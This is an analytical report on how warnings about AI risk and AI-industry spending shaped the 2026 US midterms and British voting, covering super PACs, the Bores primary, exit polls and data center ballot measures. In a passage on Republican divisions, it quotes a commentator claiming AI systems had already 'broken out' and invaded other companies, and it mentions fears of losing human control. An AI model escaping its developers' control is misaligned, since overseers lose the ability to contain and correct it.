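The survey compared how much people worried about each risk with how likely they thought it was. The loss of privacy and the replacement of low-paid workers scored high on both. Biological weapons and AI control of nuclear weapons frightened people but seemed less likely. This helps explain why frightening people is not enough to change their votes, since voters have little reason to switch parties over something they don't expect to happen.

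Diffusion claims that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map". Labour won 33 percent of the vote in 2024, but only about 44 percent of those voters said they would vote for it again. Voters leaving Labour were more concerned about AI and felt less protected than those staying. Among those leaving, people who still trusted the state tended to go to the Greens, and those who did not tended to go to Reform.

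These figures do not show that Labour lost votes because of AI. People who are disappointed with the government may also be gloomier about technology, and would have left Labour over the cost of living or immigration anyway. The report says that anxiety about AI is not the only cause. To find out whether it is a cause at all, researchers would need an experiment like Blue Rose's, but with British parties.

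### After the summer of 2026

All these tests took place before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's posts. Extinction probably still ranks below jobs, children and the environment for most people, because power bills and graduates' job prospects were no less pressing in September and the warnings offered ordinary people little to do. But the gap may have narrowed. Extinction may have done badly because people could not picture it, and the break-in gave them something to picture. The break-in also persuaded the Engagious groups that had dismissed the executives' warnings.

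Some people did act. PauseAI, which campaigns mainly about extinction, said its volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning (Formosa Deportiva, *Pull the plug*). It organized protests in Paris, London and Berlin. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never protested in this way before, joined the British direct-action group Pull the Plug after the break-in and Coxon's resignation. Soon afterward, she filmed two other activists disrupting a technology industry dinner.

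Coxon's posts had 142 million views on X, so PauseAI gained only about one volunteer for every 200,000 views, and some volunteers may have joined for other reasons. But volunteering takes far more commitment than sending one of the 96,000 emails in Seattle, and 681 new volunteers in a week is a lot for this movement. The biggest AI protest yet held in Britain, which PauseAI and Pull the Plug organized in February, drew about 300 people by Transformer's estimate, and many of them were worried about data centers and water.

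An average score can easily miss the few people a warning moves to act. If a warning turns one listener in a thousand into a full-time campaigner and leaves the rest unmoved, it will come last in a forced-choice test and still build a movement. A candidate needs thousands of ordinary voters, and would do better to talk about jobs or power bills. The Seismic test took only two days, and repeating it with the same 18 messages would show whether the ranking changed over the summer.

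## How candidates and donors used the framing in the 2026 campaign

The groups with the most AI money in the 2026 campaign mostly advertised on subjects other than AI. Two rival networks together spent more than $100 million. Investors in AI and the president of OpenAI funded one, and Anthropic was the biggest known donor to the other. The networks' ads praised candidates for opposing or supporting Donald Trump, depending on the district. Technology leaders' warnings reached the campaign mainly through speeches and interviews in which politicians quoted them against the industry.

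### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with a candidate. It followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, Fairshake spent more than $40 million in 2024 opposing Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, who lost. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as gathering a huge sum, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving money to allies in both parties. The method is supposed to rely heavily on fear, since most lawmakers would rather keep quiet about an industry than become its next target.

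Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, used federal filings to trace $125 million to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), the Brockmans gave $25 million of this, and the firm and its founders gave the rest. The newspaper also reported that the firm owns a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI says it is independent of the group these donors funded.

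Some of the sums reported in the press were probably pledges. HR NEWS (2026) noted in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that the network said at the start of 2026 it had raised $125 million, while its main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million. The committee buys few ads itself. Of the roughly $52 million it had paid out by early November, it gave $20 million to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, which backs Republicans.

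Public First, the rival network, campaigns for stricter rules. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in late 2025. Its main fundraising body is Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million and later another $20 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put the nonprofit's total at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Koltai found that the nonprofit had passed $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democratic candidates, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. Amodei also gave the network $1 million of his own.

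Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit Public First from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The condition is weaker than it seems, because Public First can use that money for other work and spend more of its other donors' money on ads. Most of those donors are anonymous, so outsiders can't check who paid for what.

Both networks spent far less than the year's biggest spender. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election and Fairshake spent $166 million.

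### What the ads talked about

Koltai reviewed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Think Big told voters in Utah that they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission, funded by the same donors, told voters in Texas that Chris Gober, a Republican, was a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also supported candidates from both parties in Texas, the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred, with ads that sounded friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience. None of these four ads mentions AI, and Koltai found that the networks' ads often left it out.

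The ads avoided AI from the beginning. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Leading the Future's first ad for Gober, in December 2025, mentioned only "promoting American technology investment" in the race with China. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported the same silence about AI in the Texas primaries. The Los Angeles Times quoted an ad for Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, that relied entirely on a compliment from Trump. Another ad praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies.

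Viewers who read the small print would have learned little from a name like Jobs and Democracy PAC. In May, the Campaign Legal Center, which monitors campaign finance, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission alleging that American Mission and Think Big were also hiding who made their ads. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the complaint alleged that each had sent more than 90 percent of its spending to two Delaware companies that had registered on the same day and listed mail centers as their addresses.

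Leaving AI out of the ads makes sense if the aim is to elect a friendly member of Congress, because many viewers dislike AI but few vote on it. Public First had less reason to avoid the subject, since most voters in both parties want more rules. It may have concluded, as the message tests would suggest, that Maloy's voters cared more about Trump's opinion of her. Viewers of these ads heard little about extinction, cures or mass unemployment, so the ads can't have done much to warn the public about AI or turn people against it.

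Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, ran ads about AI to recruit supporters rather than elect candidates. They asked people for their contact details to help the industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* estimated that the ads cost between $500,000 and $600,000 and got 10 to 12 million views by early March. The group then had at least 500,000 names, so each cost roughly a dollar. Carson called the list "vaporware". Transformer was just as skeptical of Carson's group, which describes its campaign as a fight against "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor was a company worth $380 billion.

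### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a 35-year-old state legislator and former computer engineer running in a crowded Democratic primary for a safe Manhattan seat. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires large AI developers to be more open about safety. He also wanted independent safety tests of the most advanced models and plans for a possible kill switch in case AI development turned catastrophic. In April 2026 he proposed taxing AI use and shares in frontier companies to pay people whose jobs AI replaced.

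Bores was far from the front of the field when the super PAC targeted him, and the attention helped. He told Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that the donors "sound terrified". The attacks gave him a better introduction than most first-time candidates for Congress get, because he could now tell Democrats in Manhattan that some of Trump's richest supporters were spending millions to stop him.

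Many of the attack ads criticized Bores for having worked at Palantir and taken donations from its employees, rather than for his AI law. The charge was damaging among Democrats because of the company's work on immigration enforcement. Bores said he had quit over that work. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Leading the Future's own donors included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir.

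Public First's committees then backed Bores and had spent more than $10 million by mid-June. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. The contest had started between the AI industry and a legislator, but it became one between two parts of the industry.

On 23 June, Micah Lasher won with about 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with about 11 percent, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. Bores told his supporters that regulating AI was "the fight of our time" and that he was "not discouraged".

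Outside spending was roughly even, though the result looks like a victory for Leading the Future, which had spent more than $8 million against Bores. Transformer counted over $27 million from AI-linked committees, which leaves about $19 million on Bores's side. Lasher had at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, which brings the total for Lasher or against Bores to about $18 million. Lasher also had advantages that are hard to quantify, having worked for both the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, and Governor Kathy Hochul, who endorsed him.

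Nobody knows how Bores would have done without any AI money. He might have finished well behind, because the attacks and the reply to them made him famous, or he might have won if the only spending had come from his supporters. The four-point margin is small enough for either side's ads to have mattered. The vote was also not a choice for or against regulating AI, since Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from "the two big AI companies" on children, jobs or the environment.

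The campaign worked badly as a warning to other politicians. Many OpenAI employees objected to it, and Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among the super PAC's funders, distanced himself from it in October. Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC, launched in June to oppose groups like Leading the Future. Sledge suggests that this one race may turn out to be the main story of AI money in these midterms. The two main networks spent $21.3 million on it, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries.

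### Turning the warnings on the people who gave them

Candidates did not need a super PAC to raise the risk of extinction, because the heads of AI companies had already raised it. In his victory speech in November, Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, said, "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction."

Ossoff can use the line without knowing whether AI is dangerous, and his listeners don't have to believe that it is. Either the titans are saving themselves from a real danger and leaving everyone else to face it, or they are lying. Either way, the doom warning becomes a message about rich people who don't care what happens to the public, much like the populist ads that Blue Rose Research found so effective. Ossoff also wasn't asking anyone to trust the executives, so he avoided the problem Engagious had when it cited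 worried executives to conservatives.

Ossoff beat the Republican Mike Collins by 59 percent to 41, and The Nation's *Jon Ossoff Showed Democrats How to Channel Voters’ Anger About Corruption* attributes the result to the way he connected Trump's corruption with the cost of groceries, rent and health care. The speeches it quotes at length are about insurers, landlords and hospital bills. AI was one more example of what he called "corporate disrespect", and it would be a mistake to credit his victory to his lines about it.

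Ossoff had been more specific in September, after Coxon's posts. He called for technology executives to testify before Congress "immediately" and for inspectors in their laboratories, and he named bioterrorism as one of the most significant dangers. He also said President Trump was not alarmed because he was "compromised" by the AI investments of a firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, according to The Daily Beast's *Rising Dem Star Gives Damning One-Word Verdict on Trump*.

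Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, a Democrat, made a similar case in a video that Common Dreams reported on. "The people building this technology are concerned about the loss of human control," he said. He then accused Trump of an "implicit deal" that gave technology donors a free hand on AI in return for their support.

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, took the AI builders' fears most literally. He argued that if company leaders admit they are losing control, society should not let them continue. In a Senate speech on 2 December, after the election, he was still citing warnings from leading AI researchers. He said that people who call him an alarmist are asking the public to trust "the decency, the honesty" of multibillionaires, as Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported. Like many Americans polled, he believed the industry's warnings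 but did not trust it to keep people safe.

Even a candidate with industry support could use similar language. McAdams, one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, said after winning that "AI could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids." He paired hype with doom, as the industry usually does, but described a threat to children rather than to humanity.

### Sanders and Bannon on one platform

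On 15 September, a week after Coxon's posts, Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people in Washington. Bannon is a former White House adviser to Trump and a leading voice of the nationalist right. The Future of Life Institute organized the event, the Pro-Human Assembly, to promote principles such as keeping humans in charge of AI and holding companies accountable for it.

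At a D.C. summit, Bernie Sanders said that the public had had "virtually no input" into the AI revolution and that Congress had been asleep under both parties. He called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" and challenged AI executives to stop funding super PACs against candidates who want serious guardrails (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

Bannon was angry at the same people but distanced himself from the apocalyptic warnings. "We're not doomers," he said, in remarks that WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) quoted. "But we aren't gonna give these guys carte blanche." By contrast, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) had placed Sanders on the side of the "doomers" earlier that month. Bannon's complaint was about power, and he said that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs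 anymore".

Hostility to technology executives brought Sanders and Bannon to the same event, but they disagreed about policy, most of all about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and knowledge, and to send Chinese nationals home from American laboratories. These plans conflict because a joint pause requires each government to check what the other is doing, and Bannon wanted as little contact as possible.

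### Divisions in both parties

Trump rejected the warnings. In mid-September he wrote that the people predicting AI would destroy the world had predicted the same of climate change, which he called a "HOAX", and were now "on to the next one". Asked whether he was playing down the danger, he said he was not, but that AI would be "more good than bad, by a lot". Trump treated predictions of doom as a habit of the left, although several of the people giving the warnings ran companies that his administration was promoting.

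Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said he supported guardrails but that companies should police their own safety. If Congress rushed to regulate, he said, "we will lose the race to China". His argument also rests on a catastrophe, but one caused by moving too slowly.

Many on the right were not persuaded. Within minutes of a Trump speech in Dallas, Joe Allen, a former contributor to Bannon's podcast, told a hard-right crowd across town that data centers were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken out and invaded other companies. Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* reported the remark, which presented the Hugging Face break-in as a border security problem. Allen's audience was more likely to respond to that than to a statement by Altman. Religious and family groups had been objecting since at least the previous autumn. Michael Toscano of the conservative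 Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's policy was unpopular because his chief adviser on it, David Sacks, represented Big Tech.

Republicans also disagreed about the money. The White House was displeased that Leading the Future supported Democrats, and in March a group run by a former Trump aide promised to spend $100 million on the president's AI agenda instead. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no spending in public records.

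After the election, the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that the party's message on AI had turned voters off and that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where it needed to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). A lobbyist is not the best judge of why a party lost, but this was an unusual concession from someone who works with technology companies.

Democrats agreed more in public, but their primaries showed differences. In the spring, Leading the Future's three biggest beneficiaries were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. They were Representative Ritchie Torres of New York and two former members trying to return from Illinois, Melissa Bean and Jesse Jackson Jr. Bean and Torres both faced challengers from their left. Public First also spent against a progressive in North Carolina,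 where it put more than $1.6 million into helping Representative Valerie Foushee, co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI, hold off Nida Allam.

In the general election, many Democrats found it easier to campaign against data centers than to talk about superintelligence. Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had spent heavily to defeat two years earlier, won back a Senate seat in Ohio partly by appealing to voters' unease about data centers, according to Miller and colleagues. Gina Hinojosa made the same appeal in the race for governor of Texas. Manny Rutinel's campaign in Colorado was closer to Bores's. He made his work on state AI laws central to it and won a House seat.

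### Wins, losses and safe seats

Both networks claimed success after the vote. The table uses figures that NDTV Profit published while two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Bores race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
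| Some other winners | Jared Moskowitz, Ben McAdams, Jimmy Panetta | Manny Rutinel, Scott Wiener, Valerie Foushee |
| Some other losers | Darline Graham, Laurie Buckhout, Aaron Flint | Several Republicans |

Public First's $63 million is hard to reconcile with the federal record. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Subtracting that from Sledge's primary total leaves about $23 million for Public First. Both networks then largely withdrew from the general election. The remaining $40 million may include late spending, or work that the nonprofit does not have to report.

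Of the candidates Leading the Future supported, 85 percent won, compared with 59 percent of Public First's, but much of its support went to candidates who were already likely to win. In the spring it backed Julia Letlow in Louisiana, Kurt Alme in Montana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma for the Senate. All three had Trump's endorsement and were running in states that usually elect Republicans. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that Letlow and Hern were frontrunners before the group spent money on them.

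Suppose a committee backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 percent chance. Even if its ads have no effect, it should expect 38 winners from the first group and four from the second, or 42 out of 48. Leading the Future got 41. These odds are invented, but they show that a group could roughly match Leading the Future's record by picking likely winners, without spending anything.

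The riskier bets are a bit more informative. Most of them lost, according to a *WIRED* analysis relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The most expensive was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. American Mission and a closely linked committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on her, mostly in the last weeks, and she got 46.5 percent in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Carson said her defeat proved that "being pro-data center can't help you". It doesn't prove that, because late money tends to go to candidates who are already in trouble, as she was. Their losses are as weak as evidence about the ads as wins in safe seats are. Democrats also won all over the country that night for reasons that had little to do with AI.

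Money probably matters more in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party and may not recognize the candidates. Leading the Future gave this as its reason for concentrating on primaries. In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican House primary by 30 points after a super PAC spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent, Flint. Flint also had Trump's endorsement, so the ads alone don't explain the result. In November, Flint lost to a Democrat in a district that Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had called reliably Republican. Guardrails Alliance had spent more than $1 million against him.

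Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts he interviewed thought the networks had realized how much the public disliked AI. Leading the Future's preference for primaries could explain some of the pattern, but probably not all of it, because Fairshake, its supposed model, had spent heavily in general elections.

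A group can also back a winning candidate who doesn't support its policies. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he ended up supporting the kind of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

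## How much AI counted in the November 2026 vote

Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats in the midterms, their biggest congressional landslide in half a century, according to *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* in The New Republic. More than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily in their choice. But when pollsters asked which issue mattered most, hardly anyone said AI.

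### What voters told the exit pollsters

The television networks and the Associated Press published separate stories about their exit polls, but they drew on a single survey, which the research company SSRS ran for a consortium of news organizations (The Standard, *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*). SSRS (2025) lists ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and the Associated Press as users of the same survey a year earlier. If NBC and CNN publish the same figure about AI, it is therefore a single finding. SSRS combines interviews at polling places with thousands from before the election and later adjusts the numbers to fit the actual results, so figures from election night can change (Edwards-Levy, 2025, *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*).

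Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Fifty-seven percent thought AI would do more to hurt society than to help it. In CNN's early figures, 24 percent expected it mostly to help.

Fewer voters gave AI as a major reason for their vote than corruption or the cost of living. Roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, about the same share as for the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) reported that more than half called corruption crucial, over twice the share who said the same of AI.

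In the exit poll, people rated each issue separately, which tends to produce high ratings for nearly everything, as it does in message tests. Voters gave very different answers in surveys that made them choose between issues. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll, Cato Institute (2026) cites New York Times/Siena and Gallup polls, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports post-election findings from the Republican polling firm Cygnal.

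| Survey | What voters had to do | Result for AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Exit poll, in Nazzaro and Frazin | Rate how much the issue mattered to their vote | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| NBC News, October, in Reason | Name the country's most important issue | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, October, in Cato Institute | Name the issue that would decide their vote for Congress | Under 1% |
| Cygnal, after the vote, in Mills | Say what drove their vote | 1%, the bottom option |
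| Gallup, in Cato Institute | Rank 11 issues | 10th, ahead of climate change |

Both sets of answers can be true. The exit poll is the better guide to how many voters were thinking about AI, but the low figures better show how many voted mainly because of it.

Local campaigning does not seem to have changed the exit poll answers much. Ohio voted on more data center measures than any other state, and Sherrod Brown's Senate campaign ran an ad calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). But 55 percent of Ohio's voters called AI and data centers crucial or major, about the same as nationwide. The Cato Institute puts the figure at 57 percent in Texas and 53 percent in Mississippi. Voters all over the country had apparently heard about the issue by then, whether or not there was a project nearby.

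### The eight-point calculation

In CNN's early figures, 23 percent of voters called AI crucial, and they backed Democrats by 66 percent to 31. With that 35-point lead, these voters contributed about 8 points (0.23 × 35) to the Democrats' national margin.

AI gained the Democrats eight points only if those 230 people would otherwise have split evenly. For that to be true, about 40 of the 152 Democratic voters, more than a quarter, would have had to vote Republican if AI had never come up. That's hard to believe, because people who worry about these subjects lean Democratic to begin with. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 76 percent of Democrats opposed a data center in their community, compared with 52 percent of Republicans.

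Applying the same calculation to other issues and adding the results gives an absurd total. According to The Pulse of NH's *ABC News Voter Polls explain how Democrats won the US House*, three-quarters of voters rated the economy negatively and favored Democrats by 40 points, which contributes 30 points to the party's margin. The 53 percent who strongly disapproved of Trump favored Democrats by 89 points, which contributes 47. With AI's 8, the total is 85 points, far more than any party has ever won by. The total is too high because the groups overlap, so a Democrat who dislikes Trump, the economy and AI counts three times.

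AI's effect on the result depends on how many people changed their vote because of it. Each person who switches from a Republican to a Democrat moves the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one. If one in 20 of the voters who called AI crucial switched to the Democrats because of it, the Democrats' margin grew by about 2.3 points. If one in 50 did, it grew by 0.9. An exit poll cannot show which figure is closer, or whether the true number is zero.

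Eight points is also not strictly an upper limit, because AI may have swayed some of the people who called it a major factor, or brought out people who would have stayed home. Isabel Nissley, an environment reporter in Cincinnati, said in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) that concerns about data centers "drove Ohioans to the polls". Turnout in Ohio was the highest since 1990, but the state also had hard-fought races for governor and senator.

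The August survey provides somewhat stronger evidence of an effect. Among opponents of data centers, 48 percent intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favor the Democrat after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics. Partisanship alone therefore doesn't explain the link, though the article doesn't report how strong it was after those controls. The influence could also run the other way, because people who have already decided to vote Democratic may adopt the party's position on data centers.

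### One question about two subjects

The exit poll combined AI and data centers in one question. Voters could have answered "crucial" because they thought superintelligence could kill their children, expected software to take their jobs, or had seen their electricity bills double. The 23 percent figure is therefore very weak evidence of how technology leaders' warnings affected voters.

Other evidence suggests that power, water and noise mattered more than distrust of AI. When the August survey, which predates Coxon's posts, asked people to explain their views on data centers in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Thirteen percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale use. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained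 edge* (2026) describes a Hart Research survey in which voters blamed data centers for worsening energy prices more than they blamed oil and gas companies, Trump or anything else. Climate Power, which published the findings, campaigns for clean energy and had reason to stress this one.

Voters connect AI with data centers. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI does more harm than good opposed a data center in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Some objections go beyond electricity use. Brent Buchanan, the founder of Cygnal, told a *Newsweek* webinar that focus group participants called data centers "soulless" buildings, and that some wondered whether they would expand surveillance.

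Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor on the same panel, thought executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxiety. He may well be right, but this was his impression rather than a study's finding. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, had heard a vaguer complaint from voters, who he said were angry that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control".

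### Which party voters trusted on AI

Neither party had much of an advantage on AI. In an April Fox News poll, 51 percent of voters said Democrats would handle it better and 46 percent chose Republicans, a gap that Balara reported as within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge in mid-September, just after the most widely reported warnings. It was the poll's only good result for Republicans. If the warnings had been helping the party that wanted stricter rules, it would be surprising for that party to be behind at that point.

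The lead may have been so small and changeable because many voters trusted neither party on AI. In CNN's early exit poll figures, 43 percent held that view. In the Fox News poll, the answers for the two parties added up to 97 percent, so almost everyone picked one, presumably including many who had little faith in either.

On data centers, by contrast, Hart Research found that voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats by 21 points by Election Day, whereas neither party had led in August. Climate Power's memo also cites $311 million spent on ads that mentioned AI data centers, $234 million of it by Democrats. Coxon's posts and Amodei's essay appeared in the same months and could have contributed to the change, but ads that tied Republicans to data centers are a much more direct explanation.

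### The local votes on data centers

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers, according to Ballotpedia, an online election reference. Opponents of development won 40. Mills counts 27 restrictions or statements of opposition that voters approved and 13 proposals favorable to data centers that they rejected. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for data centers and other developments.

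Other trackers counted differently. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* puts the number of measures at 45, and FOX 2 Detroit cites a consultancy that counted 44 approved restrictions. In these counts, the industry lost nearly everywhere, often by a lot. Perry, in northeast Ohio, approved restrictions with 87 percent of the vote. Ohio's 11 proposed bans averaged about 73 percent of the vote, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*.

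The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban on data centers, cautions against reading too much into the tally. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval. Measures elsewhere varied just as widely. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reported that one Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The article's headline is wrong, since no state voted on a ban and many of the local measures were milder.

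The concentration in Ohio doesn't explain the result, though, since the industry also lost 19 of the 20 votes held elsewhere. The bigger problem is that a measure gets on the ballot only where somebody cares enough to put it there. Conserve Ohio, which wants to ban large data centers statewide, worked with the people behind ten of Ohio's 21 measures, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55 percent of adults across the state opposed a data center in their community, while the bans averaged 73 percent support. Some of that gap comes from undecided people, who are counted in a poll but not in a referendum. The rest probably reflects where the votes took place.

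These local measures also gave voters a much easier choice than a congressional race does, because Republicans could reject a data center without voting against their party. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in how they voted on data centers. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

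### Rival accounts of the result

Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors data centers, argued the day after the vote that they had been a major issue, though it thought it silly to credit any single issue with the size of the Democrats' win. Its best point is that the 3 percent in the NBC poll may understate the issue's importance. Voters object to data centers chiefly because of electricity prices, so some who named the cost of living as their top issue may also have been thinking about data centers. Their concern, though, would have been their bills.

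Reason also acknowledged that Democrats who put data centers at the front of their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, which weakens its case. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats little to distinguish them. Democrats may also have used the message most in difficult races. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott said the state would stop issuing new permits for data centers, but he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called it a pause "in name only".

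Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats it had counted were AI "boosters" on its own scorecard of lawmakers. It did not report how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If that share was also 87 percent, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans. Republicans in Congress favored data centers on average, so in a year when voters turned on the party, many boosters would have lost whatever they thought about AI.

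Investment analyst Aidan Yao made the strongest claim, telling Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The exit poll makes this claim very hard to defend. Forty-three percent of House voters said they meant their vote to express opposition to Trump, and nearly all of them chose a Democrat. CBS News's (2026) explanation of how Democrats won covered prices, tariffs, immigration and the war with Iran, but not AI.

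Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called data centers and AI "low salience" issues. His group has an interest in this view because it wants Democrats to reconcile with Silicon Valley, but polls that made respondents choose among issues support him. Those polls don't show that politicians can ignore the subject. Cygnal's respondents put AI last among the reasons for their vote, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

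Southern New Jersey's 2nd congressional district is about as good a test of AI's effect on the vote as the election offers. Jeff Van Drew, a Republican who had won by 17 points in 2024, lost by three points to Zack Mullock, the mayor of Cape May. A company was building a large AI data center in the middle of the district, one of its developers had called Van Drew's support "critical", and Mullock attacked him for it. Mullock did best in the county where the data center stands. He had good reason to credit his own message, but he told The New Republic that he wasn't sure how much it had mattered. Voters mostly asked him whether he would be a decent human being, with affordability a distant second. He thought that if the data center had helped him, it was because it brought together money in politics, corruption, Big Tech's power and the question of how to regulate AI.

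## How the warnings have been used in lobbying and lawmaking

Technology leaders addressed many of their warnings to governments rather than voters, and often made requests alongside them. In an early example, Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023 that the government license the most capable models.

The Biden administration took a milder approach, obtaining voluntary safety commitments from seven leading AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier models specifies that nothing in it is mandatory or part of a federal licensing regime, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

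### Who gains from safety rules

The charge of regulatory capture depends on the cost of compliance. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.04 percent of it, while a start-up that has raised $20 million would spend all of that in a year. Warnings of extinction make such rules easier to defend, since few politicians want to oppose restrictions on a technology that might kill everyone.

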